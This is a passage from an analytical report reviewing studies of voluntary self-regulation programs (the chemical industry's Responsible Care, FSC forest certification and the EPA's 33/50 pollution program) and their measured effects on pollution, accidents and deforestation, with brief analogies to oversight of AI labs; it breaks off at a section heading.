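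They then estimated what a plant of a given size and product line would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. Besides dirtier firms, the program attracted large firms and those with famous names. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies and brands they recognized.)

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members that had started with similar scores. The firm-level gap was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

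King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects model, which removes any lasting difference between members and non-members by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The gap rose to 0.070, but the margin of error nearly tripled because few firms had changed their status, and the result was no longer significant. When they compared individual plants instead of firms, the gap shrank from 0.021 to 0.009 and was also no longer significant. The fixed-effects estimates are too imprecise to show that members fell behind, and they provide no evidence that members pulled ahead.

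King and Lenox also compared emission cuts before and during the program. Non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster in 1990–96 than in 1987–89, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster. This difference remained when King and Lenox added fixed effects. The comparison's main weakness is the short period before the program, for which they also had to estimate the size of many plants.

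King and Lenox think that membership may have reduced the pressure on companies to improve. Outsiders couldn't easily see what a company was doing, so a careless member could benefit from the program's reputation while making less effort. They also mention a more favorable interpretation of the comparison over time, that the program drew attention to non-members and pushed them to clean up. In a comparison of members with non-members, that benefit would look like a failure of the program.

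In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that King and Lenox relied on poor data about changes in plants' output. Plants were asked to report the ratio of one year's production to the previous year's, and a plant whose output had dropped by 20% might write 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also want a better correction for selection than a fixed-effects model that depended on a handful of firms.

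The study followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, some of which described a firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow a reason to join but no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. This argument fails if engineers apply what they learn in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, but that error would make the program look better than it was.

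In an unadjusted comparison, members' plants released roughly 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than non-members' plants. With instrumental variables, the difference fell to 3–5% and was no longer statistically significant, so most of the gap seems to have arisen because dirtier firms were more likely to join. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, which makes a large average benefit very unlikely.

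Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also checked whether some plants had benefited despite the low average effect. They estimated a statistically significant reduction in pollution at only about 1% of participating plants. The dirtiest plants did somewhat better than the rest, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members.

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It studied 3,278 plants over the same years and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset roughly four years of decline.

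That estimate is above the top of the working paper's range. Two likely reasons are that the sample grew by a fifth and the instruments changed. The working paper also used a firm's membership in the previous year as an instrument, which the published version doesn't list. That instrument was questionable, because a firm that joined last year for some hidden reason probably still has that reason this year. The switch from pollution per employee to total pollution doesn't explain the higher estimate, because pollution per employee also rose in the published version, by 15.1%.

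This result deserves caution because it changed so much between versions. Pollution per employee is also a poor substitute for pollution per ton of product. If members automated faster than other companies, they would have released more per worker even if each ton of chemicals became cleaner to make. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried other measures in the working paper and still found no reduction. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Responsible Care failed to lower its members' pollution, but weaker evidence that it raised it.

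### Did members have fewer accidents?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers set up a program modeled on Responsible Care. At the time there was no good evidence that Responsible Care prevented accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tested whether it did. They combined the pollution database with federal records of workplace accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three. The 2,963 plants in their sample had 304 such accidents between 1988 and 2001.

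Responsible Care members had more accidents than non-members (1.59 a year per 100 plants, against 1.12), but they tended to run larger and more hazardous plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran controlled for plant size, pollution, union membership and past safety inspections, then used an instrumental variable to account for differences they couldn't observe.

The instrument for membership was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the Clean Air Act classifies as hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a large share had to install new controls anyway, so following the program's pollution code cost them less and joining for the publicity was more worthwhile. The equipment that burns off or absorbs these pollutants does little to prevent falls or tank explosions, so the share should affect accidents only through membership.

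By this method, membership lowered the accident rate by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Matching member plants with similar non-member plants gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Measured against members' recorded rate, that is a fall of somewhat under a third. At $26 million of property damage per accident, the two estimates imply savings of about $800 million and $180 million a year.

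The larger estimate is hard to believe once it is set beside the recorded accident rates.

| Accidents a year per 100 plants | All serious accidents | Accidents involving process safety or the program's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Members, estimated with the program | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Members, estimated without the program | 4.31 | 6.70 |

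For the 69% figure to be right, members without the program would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. The bottom row also gives a rate of 6.70 for accidents involving process safety or the codes, which is impossible because they are a subset of all serious accidents, whose rate is 4.31. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated the two columns separately, and with so few accidents, each estimate could easily be far off.

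Later data are inconclusive. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, applied much the same method to 1995–2004 and found no significant reduction. They found a reduction for 2005–2010 that was significant only at the 10% level, and no significant reduction for the two periods combined. The instrument also predicted membership differently. Firms with a larger share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join in the original data but, if anything, less likely to join in the 1995–2004 data.

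Li and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the program might have worked mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry may have since caught up. The matching estimate seems more believable than the other original figure, though hidden differences between firms could still distort it.

### Why safety might improve when pollution doesn't

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why Responsible Care might have reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Routine toxic releases mostly harm other people, and many of the chemicals in the inventory weren't regulated. Preventing accidents can also be cheap if the main problem is inattentive managers, whereas cutting pollution often requires new equipment.

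Self-interest may explain why safety is easier to improve than pollution, but it can't by itself explain why members would improve more than non-members. Non-members' plants can explode too, and their owners had the same reasons to prevent it.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that the program draws managers' attention to safety. A chief executive who must sign a yearly report and then face other executives may start asking questions about safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. But attention alone can't explain why the results differed for safety and pollution, because the same executive also signed off on the pollution code. The explanation must also include managers' incentives. The program directs their attention to a problem, and they fix it if doing so is cheap or profitable.

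Li and colleagues use self-interest to explain nearly the opposite result. They suggest that outside audits didn't reduce accidents because companies would have followed the safety rules anyway. If that had been equally true in the 1990s, the original program shouldn't have made much difference either.

The accident records allow a rough test of whether companies mainly prevent what hurts them. If they do, the program should do most to reduce fires, explosions and leaks, which destroy property as well as injuring people. The estimated reduction was larger for accidents involving process safety or the codes, at 5.75 per 100 plants, but that figure depends on the impossible 6.70 in the table, so it is weak evidence. A better test would use the pollution data to check whether members made larger cuts to releases that waste a valuable raw material than to releases that cost them nothing.

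Another possible explanation for the contrast is a change in reporting. Plants estimate their own toxic releases, and a company that joins a program about waste may start counting it more carefully. Its recorded pollution would then rise even if its actual pollution didn't. Recorded deaths would be less affected, because a death is much harder to miss. King and Lenox raise the possibility that members reported more accurately. Their fixed-effects model would remove a reporting difference that had always existed, but not one that began when a firm joined.

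Regulation could also have contributed. In 1992 the federal workplace safety agency introduced a rule on process safety, partly in response to Bhopal. The rule applied to both members and non-members, but it probably mattered most at plants with the most dangerous processes. If members owned more of those plants, some of the rule's benefits could look like effects of the program in a simple comparison.

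The contrast may instead come mostly from the methods. The pollution studies used several instruments, while the large accident estimate relied on one that later changed direction. With matching, the results differ much less, showing a modest reduction in accidents and none in pollution. That difference may still be real, and the attention argument could reasonably explain it, but the evidence doesn't justify designing a program on the assumption that a pledge will cut accidents by two-thirds.

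King and Lenox offer another reason for the program's weak effect on pollution. The companies shared a reputation, and a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of what factories emit. The program may have protected that reputation, since Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to the others after the program began.

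### What outside audits changed

King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. The association was already moving toward outside verification when they wrote. In 2002 its board made third-party certification compulsory, with the first round of audits to run from 2005 to the end of 2007.

Phillips, who ran the program for the association, gave its reasons in the magazine *Quality Digest* in 2006. Progress had leveled off in some areas, and few outsiders recognized or supported the program. By the association's count, the share of the program's activities covered by legal requirements had also risen, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002.

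This count of activities doesn't show how much each one mattered, but it complicates the idea that Responsible Care pre-empted regulation. Most of what the program asked for became compulsory anyway, although the rules might have come sooner or been stricter without it. The count also affects how to read the later studies, because once the law requires most of a program's practices, non-members have to follow them too. Comparing members with non-members then measures only the effect of the remaining quarter, even if all the practices work.

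Some members disliked the idea of audits. Phillips recalls worries that certification would replace the program's ethics with paperwork, and a concern, which turned out to be reasonable, that there was little proof that management systems improved performance.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They used difference-in-differences, with instruments to correct for selection, and found that certification had no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) similarly compared accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect.

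The accident result is much less informative than it sounds because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the study used a larger sample, but its 1,460 facilities had only 150 accidents in 16 years. Members together averaged 3.2 accidents a year before 2005 and 3.8 afterward, so a single bad year could change the comparison.

In that version, the estimated effect of certification was an extra 0.09 accidents a year per 100 plants, with a standard error of 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 fewer accidents to 0.62 more. Members' average rate was 0.81, so the data are consistent with certification either halving accidents or increasing them by three-quarters. The data were too imprecise to reveal even quite a large effect, so they don't establish Li and colleagues' 2014 conclusion that certification put no extra pressure on members to improve safety.

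Emissions are easier to study because most plants release something every year. The failure to find an improvement there is more troubling, and what the auditors were looking for may explain it. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of the emissions study, stress that certification covered management systems. An auditor confirmed that a company had procedures for setting goals and checking its progress toward them. The company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions, so certification made a process standard more credible without turning it into an outcome standard. (Outside evaluators at AI labs can likewise check a lab's procedures, the behavior of its models, or both.)

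Although the audits were mandatory, auditors visited only a company's headquarters and some of its plants. By 2006, according to Phillips, they had certified about 100 facilities and expected to reach about 300 by the end of 2007. Li and colleagues counted all members' plants as certified from 2005 onward, including those no auditor had visited. Companies had known since 2002 that audits were coming, so some may have made improvements early, which would make the change after 2005 look smaller.

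Certification could have helped in a way that these comparisons miss, because audits may persuade careless companies to leave, making membership a better signal. The association had about 180 members in the late 1990s and a little over 120 in 2006, though mergers could account for some of the drop. In their 2014 version, Li and colleagues removed companies that left between 2001 and 2005 from the later data. This was a sensible way to keep the two groups separate, but their estimate therefore can't show whether the companies that left were the careless ones.

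King and Lenox's proposal about penalties remains largely untested. The new auditors were outsiders, but they didn't judge results, and their main sanction was taking away the certificate a company needed for membership. A program that fined companies for missing an emissions target, or published each plant's failures, would test the proposal much better.

### The industry's own figures

The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* presents the program far more favorably, crediting it with "driving continual improvement." It tells readers not to take the industry's word for it, because members must undergo third-party audits. Those audits confirm that companies have carried out the program's requirements, but they don't show that the requirements reduced harm.

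Simple trends can make the program look very good, and a trade association could publish them in good faith. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. Over ten years, those rates amount to reductions of about 70% for members and 23% for non-members.

Members' apparent advantage in cutting pollution doesn't contradict the finding that membership failed to reduce it. Members started out dirtier and had more to cut, and King and Lenox found that firms with bad scores tended to improve fastest whether or not they belonged. Part of this is chance, since a plant that has a large leak one year will usually look better the next, even if its managers do nothing. The plant-level analysis uses instrumental variables to try to estimate how members' plants would have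 done without the program, and the apparent advantage disappears in that comparison.

The program's critics have published figures with the same flaw. PIRG's *Irresponsible Care* counted at least 25,188 accidents at members' facilities since 1990, or about five a day, and found no decline. Its definition of an accident must be far broader than Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's, since they found only 304 at members' and non-members' plants combined. Because PIRG's headline numbers cover only members, they can't show how many accidents, if any, the program prevented.

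## Impact studies of forest certification

Forests are easier to check from outside than chemical plants, which estimate their own toxic releases. Satellites record where tree cover disappears each year, and researchers have used those images to study the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies well-managed forests. FSC gives environmental and social groups a vote on its rules and requires outside audits, whereas chemical companies wrote Responsible Care's codes and at first graded themselves.

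### How the label works

Environmental groups founded FSC in 1993, a year after the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to produce a global agreement to stop deforestation. *‘Glocalizing’ land-use and forest governance in the tropics* describes the label as an alternative to boycotting forest products. FSC's members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, each with separate sections for the global North and South. FSC has ten principles and 57 criteria, which serve as a worldwide minimum for national standards (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level*, 2025). It prohibits converting natural forest to other uses, an outcome standard that satellite images can help check. Other rules protect threatened species, workers' rights and Indigenous people's claims to land.

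Auditors from an independent certification body inspect a forest before the company managing it receives a certificate. Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020) explain in *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation* that the certificate lasts five years and that the auditors return every year. Once certified, the company can sell its wood under the FSC label, which should earn it higher prices, a better reputation and access to buyers who refuse uncertified wood.

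By 2019 FSC covered more than 200 million hectares, about 5% of the world's forest. Worry about tropical deforestation inspired certification, but Dröge and colleagues note that about 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America. Their figure includes PEFC, a competing label that European forestry associations founded. Most of the careful studies cover the tropics, where forests are disappearing fastest to farming, so they often include only a few certified companies.

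### Who is clearing the forest

The clearest reduction in deforestation was in Chile. By the end of the twentieth century, the leading cause of deforestation there was timber companies replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations, so a company that accepted FSC's rules could stop the practice on its own land.

*Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) compared FSC with two other programs that also banned the conversion of natural forest to plantations. One was CERTFOR, a label the forestry trade association developed with government-linked agencies. The other was the Joint Solutions Project, a 2003 agreement between environmental groups and Chile's two largest timber companies. The American retailer Home Depot helped arrange the agreement. Before then, environmental groups had been running newspaper advertisements in the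 United States urging people to buy only FSC-certified Chilean wood.

Heilmayr and Lambin matched participating properties with similar ones outside the programs, then used difference-in-differences to compare conversion in 1986–2001 with conversion in 2001–2011. In the first period, the average property in the sample converted 2.35% of its natural forest each year. On properties with only FSC certification, the annual conversion rate fell by 0.87 percentage points relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.24). The Joint Solutions Project alone reduced the rate by 0.51 points, and CERTFOR alone had no significant effect.

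Pooling all three programs gives a smaller and less certain estimate, a 2% to 23% reduction in conversion. The estimate is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the tendency of properties owned by the same company to have similar conversion rates. The programs saved about 3,800 hectares, while owners converted 124,000 hectares over the 25 years. That is a modest result for rules that were supposed to end conversion, though the second period includes several years before most companies had joined a program.

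FSC did better than CERTFOR, possibly because environmental groups had helped write FSC's rules. Heilmayr and Lambin lean toward this explanation but accept that three programs are too few to establish it. The companies that chose FSC had also been clearing less forest beforehand, and their clearing may already have been following a different trend.

In much of the tropics, people other than the loggers clear the forest. Rana and Sills (2024), in *Inviting oversight*, point out that loggers in the American tropics usually take selected trees and leave most of the forest standing. The danger is that farmers can then reach the logged forest more easily and clear it. A certified company can close its roads and send out patrols, but it can't control what its neighbors do.

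Studies in such places have mostly found little or no effect on deforestation. In Mexico, Blackman and colleagues compared matched forest areas over time and could not detect any reduction, even after 16 years. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025), a review for the Green Climate Fund's evaluation unit, includes only five certification studies that met its standards, among them the Mexican study and one about coffee. The five had mixed results and measured such different things that Doswald and colleagues couldn't average them. Dröge and colleagues list two further studies, which found a 0.1% reduction in forest loss in one of three regions of Peru and a 0.03% reduction in one of four regions of Cameroon.

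The Brazilian Amazon may be an exception. Rana and Sills used data from 2001 to 2019 for the states of Pará and Rondônia to compare small squares of certified forest with similar squares in forests that were also legally set aside for sustainable logging but were not certified, or not yet. After correcting for systematic differences between the certified forests and the others, they found that certification reduced the probability of deforestation, though the result held up better in some regions than in others.

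Rana and Sills conclude that certification can help most where government is weak and the pressure to clear land is high. This is plausible, because an annual inspection adds more where nobody else is inspecting. The finding also complicates the contrast with Chile, since a company that can't control its neighbors may still be able to deter them. FSC summarized the study under the title "FSC can play a decisive role in combatting deforestation in the Amazon", which is a good deal stronger than the study's conclusion.

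### When only a few forests have certificates

In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) found larger benefits in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where four logging companies had obtained certificates between 2005 and 2007. They compared villages that overlapped with the four certified concessions (areas where the government lets a company log) with villages in ordinary concessions, matching them on conditions in 2000 such as poverty, forest cover and distance to sawmills.

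By this estimate, certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. It also cut the incidence of air pollution by 31%, dependence on firewood by 33%, respiratory infections by 32%, and malnutrition by an average of one person per village. It had no significant effect on forest fires. However, it increased the area of forest with holes in it by an average of 4 square kilometers per village.

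The health results are possible, since certified companies in Indonesia paid for clinics and other village programs. But they are surprisingly large for certificates that were mostly about two years old. The malnutrition count covers the three years up to 2008, so part of it predates some of the certificates. The air pollution data come from villages' own reports in a government survey. The study also has far fewer independent cases than villages. If one of the four companies had an unusually good manager, every village in its concession would look better, and matching villages on poverty or distance to a sawmill wouldn't correct for that.

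The synthetic control method deals with this problem by studying one certified forest at a time. A researcher collects several years of data on the forest from before its certification, along with data on uncertified forests nearby. A computer then searches for a weighted average of the uncertified forests, called the "synthetic control", that closely follows the certified forest over those years. The researcher keeps the weights fixed and uses the average to estimate what would have happened to the certified forest without a certificate.

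In this invented example, a forest receives its certificate at the end of year 3.

| Tree cover lost | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified forest A | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Uncertified forest B | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.36% | 0.40% |
| Synthetic control (75% A, 25% B) | 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.25% |
| Certified forest | 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.17% |

The mixture of A and B matches the certified forest exactly for three years, though neither resembles it alone. In year 4 the mixture loses 0.25% of its trees and the certified forest loses 0.17%, so certification reduced tree loss by an estimated 0.08 percentage points, or about a third.

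The last step is to check whether a gap of that size could easily be luck. Suppose the researcher has data on 19 uncertified forests. The researcher runs a placebo test on each one by pretending it was certified at the end of year 3 and building a synthetic control for it from the others. If six of the 19 show a gap of at least 0.08 points, the certified forest's result is unremarkable. If none do, the certified forest has the largest gap of the 20, which would happen by chance about one time in 20.

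The method probably accounts for some unmeasured influences on tree loss, such as good management, better than ordinary matching does, provided the mixture tracks the forest's tree loss for long enough before certification. It fails when no mixture fits, or when something else happens to the forest around the time of certification. It could in principle suit an industry as small as frontier AI, but it would need comparable labs outside the program and records of harm from years before the program began.

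Rana and Sills (2017), in *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests*, applied the synthetic control method to ten certified forests, three in Brazil, three in Gabon and four in Indonesia, with data up to 2012. In all but one zone of Brazil, the certified forests lost less than 0.25% of their tree cover a year. Researchers can judge the effect of certification only by comparing these losses with those of a synthetic control over the same years.

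Most estimates suggested that certification had reduced tree loss, but in placebo tests few could be distinguished from chance. In the three forests with the best-fitting synthetic controls, loss fell in the first year after certification and again in 2012, and the falls in Brazil and Indonesia were statistically significant. Across all ten forests and all years, some results showed less loss and others showed more. With that many estimates, a few would probably be significant even if certification had no effect.

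Three of the four Indonesian companies are also among the four that Miteva and colleagues studied, so the two studies disagree partly about the same concessions. The difference must come from their methods and from what each one measured. Miteva and colleagues counted everything inside village boundaries, including protected land, whereas Rana and Sills looked at the concession itself and required stronger evidence before ruling out chance. The Indonesian result is encouraging but less secure than it appears from the headline numbers.

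Rana and Sills also found a possible reason the Brazilian results were so uneven. They separated small patches of lost trees, which may come from logging, from large patches, which more likely come from clearing land for farming. Certification reduced the small patches in every year after it began but had no consistent effect on the large ones. One would expect this if certified companies logged more carefully but could not reliably keep farmers out.

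### Management plans in the Congo Basin

Tritsch and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2010, deforestation in Cameroon, Gabon, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic was 74% lower in logging concessions with an approved management plan than in similar concessions without one. This difference should not be credited to FSC certification, because the law requires these plans and a company needs an approved one before it can apply for certification.

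A management plan divides a concession into blocks, and the company logs one block a year, then leaves it for 25 to 30 years. Tritsch and colleagues think that plans reduce deforestation because companies stop returning to the same places and close their old roads, which keeps out farmers and illegal loggers. The reduction took time to appear and was largest around villages. However, Brandt and colleagues had earlier found more deforestation in the Republic of Congo's concessions with plans than in similar ones without, which started a dispute that lasted several years.

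The legal requirement was only loosely binding. Companies were supposed to have a plan within three years of receiving a logging permit, but they took nine years on average, and only 5% of concessions met the deadline. The forest administration's approval didn't guarantee that a company would follow its plan either. Certification might help here, since FSC's auditors visit every year to check whether the company is doing what it promised.

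If a study compared certified concessions with concessions that had no management plan, its estimate of certification's effect would include the effect of the plan. To isolate the effect of certification, a study has to compare two concessions with approved plans, only one of which is certified. The same problem arises when an AI company voluntarily promises something the law already requires.

### What satellites can't see

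Romero, Sills and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the impacts of Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification*, observe that FSC did not explicitly design certification to stop deforestation. They suggest that so many studies measure deforestation because researchers can use satellite images without the company's permission or a trip to the forest. Some clearing may be part of a fair agreement with people who live inside a concession. Tree-cover data can also miss the damage that careless logging does to the trees left behind.

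Satellite studies do not detect hunting. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and a forest can lose most of its elephants without looking any different from space. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) placed 474 automatic cameras in 14 concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2021. They paired each of seven certified concessions with the nearest uncertified one that had similar terrain and forest, and ran the cameras in both at the same time, usually for two to three months.

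The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 species. Mammals appeared 1.5 times as often in certified concessions as in uncertified ones. Forest elephants appeared 2.5 times as often, and animals weighing 10 to 30 kilograms 3.5 times as often. Animals under 10 kilograms showed no difference. Field teams also found fewer snares, cartridges and hunting camps in the certified concessions.

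Less hunting is a good explanation for why large animals were more common in the certified concessions, because hunters prefer large animals, which also take longer to recover. If these concessions simply had richer forest, small animals should have been more common there too. FSC's rules give companies several ways to reduce hunting, such as closing old roads, employing rangers, banning the transport of wild meat and giving workers other meat to eat.

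It is less clear that certification caused companies to do these things. Zwerts and colleagues have no photographs from before the certificates, so they can't rule out that the five certified companies had always guarded their land better. Another certified company refused to let them in, possibly for a reason that would have affected the results. Elephants also roam across several concessions and avoid places where people hunt them. If some moved from an uncertified concession to the certified one next door, the gap between the two would widen without any increase in the total number of elephants.

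The results for people are weaker. *The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses* reports that both labels led companies in Chile to comply better with the law, and that FSC prompted some improvements beyond what the law requires. Certification did not settle long-standing conflicts over workers' rights and Indigenous people's land claims, even though FSC's rules cover both. An auditor can check whether a company has closed a road much more easily than whether it has treated a land claim fairly.

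### Why national totals reveal little

Several researchers have asked whether countries with more certified forest lose fewer trees. Dröge and colleagues found no significant association in data from more than 113 countries between 2005 and 2019. Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (2026), found none between 2013 and 2023 either. But Boubacar and Sissoko, in *Sustainable forest management through certification and wood products trade* (2025), studied 70 countries from 2000 to 2021 and concluded that certification increases forest cover. They relied on governments' reports about their own forests, while the other two studies used satellite data.

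The satellite data are more trustworthy, but a null result at national scale is weak evidence against the label. If FSC certified 5% of a country's forest and cut tree loss there by a fifth, the country's total loss would fall by just 1%, assuming certified forest would otherwise have lost trees at the same rate as the rest. A dry summer or a change in timber prices could easily hide that. The national studies do show that certification at its present size isn't visibly reducing the world's forest loss, which matters to any government that hopes to rely on it.

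National totals could in theory reveal whether logging has shifted from certified forests to others, which studies of single forests miss. If certified companies cut less and their competitors cut more to meet the same demand, the certified forests look better even though the country is no better off. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier global study that found signs of this. Heilmayr and Lambin looked for it in Chile and found no extra clearing on properties near the participating ones, though the extra demand for wood could have shifted further away.

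FSC could make this much easier to study by publishing its maps of certified areas in full. Because it doesn't, Taylor and colleagues had to use national totals. With the boundaries, anyone could check a certified forest against satellite images. FSC's label depends on outside verification, so it has an obvious reason to allow that, even if some of its members would dislike it.

### Telling changed behavior from careful companies

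Some of the best results for certification, including those for elephants, could reflect companies that were already careful before they were certified. Rana and Sills cite evidence that certification appeals more to companies with good environmental records. A company may also get a new owner or an important European customer, and for that reason both improve its logging and apply for a certificate. The label would not have caused the improvement, and neither matching nor difference-in-differences can fully correct for that.

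Better evidence would require measurements from before companies apply for certification. Some companies in Kalimantan applied as early as 2000 but didn't receive their certificates until about 2006. If they improved their logging during those years to pass the first audit, a study that began in 2006 would miss this effect of certification because the improvements would already be part of its baseline. FSC (2026) has published a design for a study of certification's social effects that would collect data before and after certification, in both certified and uncertified areas.

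The choice of comparison group matters as much as the timing. Companies that will apply for certification in a few years make a better comparison than companies that never will, because they have shown the same interest in the label. A lottery would be better still. If a donor offered to pay for certification and more companies applied than it could afford, it could choose among them at random, and any later difference between the companies chosen and the rest would be due to the offer. Romero and colleagues say such experiments are still uncommon in conservation.

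A program's effect is also easier to judge when companies are in it because of a bad record. Environmental groups aimed the campaign behind Chile's Joint Solutions Project at timber companies they wanted to reform, and properties where a lot of forest had been cleared were especially likely to be included. Since these companies didn't join because they were already careful, the fall in clearing on their land is better evidence of changed behavior than a similar fall among FSC's early volunteers, although some of them may have been running out of forest worth converting.

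Losing a certificate can also show whether certification affects logging. FSC suspended its certificates in Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so companies there lost the label for reasons unrelated to how they logged. If certification had been restraining them, their logging should have become more like that of uncertified companies in the same regions. The war also disrupted the timber trade, but for both groups. The change may turn out to be small, since earlier research in Russia's northern forests, cited by Dröge and colleagues, found large-scale clearcutting about as common on certified land as elsewhere.

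## Results from other voluntary safety and environmental programs

Responsible Care and FSC differ in who wrote the rules, who checked compliance and what the rules demanded, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences mattered. Four other programs add to the comparison. The American 33/50 program set numerical pollution targets. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and outside auditors check compliance with it. Sustainable Slopes asked American ski areas to protect the environment but didn't check whether they did. Nuclear plant operators inspect one another, while a regulator also oversees the industry.

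### The 33/50 program's numerical targets

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary program to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The goal was to reduce releases from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. According to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008), the EPA first wrote to the 509 companies that released the most. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 had joined.

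A company that refused, fell short or dropped out faced no penalty. The targets were also looser than they sound, because they applied to the national total. No company had to set its own target, though more than 82% of participants did. Companies that joined got technical advice and a little publicity, such as a certificate of appreciation. The program's main strength was that outsiders could follow its progress, since all 17 chemicals were already in the public Toxics Release Inventory.

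By the EPA's count, releases had halved by 1994, a year early. Between 1990 and 1996 they fell by 59.3% at participating companies and 42.9% at the others. But the EPA measured the halving from a 1988 baseline, so it credited the program with cuts that companies made before the first invitation. An international treaty was also phasing out two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer, and companies were preparing for new federal limits on hazardous air pollutants.

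### Why studies of 33/50 disagree

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that joining the program significantly reduced chemical companies' releases between 1991 and 1993. Innes and Sam put Khanna and Damon's estimate of the reduction at less than 19%. Using data on 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995, they estimated a larger reduction, equal to more than 45% of participants' 1990 releases. However, Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied companies in 19 industries and concluded that releases were falling for reasons unrelated to the program.

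A general downward trend can't fully explain the program's measured effect, because Innes and Sam allowed for it. They found that at least 70% of the effect came in the first year. This could be because companies started with easy fixes, or because some joined because they already had a cut planned, although Innes and Sam tried to correct for selection.

Studies also differ in whether they count participation by plant or by company. The EPA listed a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. If a company has ten plants with equal releases, and two take part and halve theirs while the other eight change nothing, the company's total falls by only 10%. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) used records of which plants took part and found that those plants cut their releases significantly faster than others. The effect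 was weaker in company-level records.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, used plant-level records and found no significant effect. They compared 126 participating plants with 1,908 non-participating plants owned by participating companies. This comparison removes many differences between companies, but it understates the program's effect if companies shared what they learned with all their plants. They also found no significant effect in a broader sample of 8,583 plants, which included plants owned by companies that never joined.

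Bi and Khanna's result is fragile. When Vidovic and Khanna applied the same method to their own data, the sign changed, and participation was associated with higher releases, though only at the 10% significance level. The difference probably lies in the data, such as which plants each team managed to match to an owner.

Toxicity could matter too, because a company can cut its total by releasing less of a mild chemical and more of a dangerous one. Vidovic and Khanna report that a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran, which weighted the chemicals by toxicity, also found no reduction. But Innes and Sam got similar results with and without weighting. Some reduction seems more likely than none, since researchers using different data have found one, but the estimates range from nothing to almost half.

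The program may also have unofficially rewarded companies with fewer inspections. The EPA said that joining wouldn't affect how it enforced the law, but Innes and Sam found that a recent enforcement action made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join, and that by 1995 participants' plants had 37% fewer inspections than they otherwise would have. If companies joined to be inspected less, they acted out of self-interest, but by the study's estimates they also polluted less.

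### What happened after 33/50 ended

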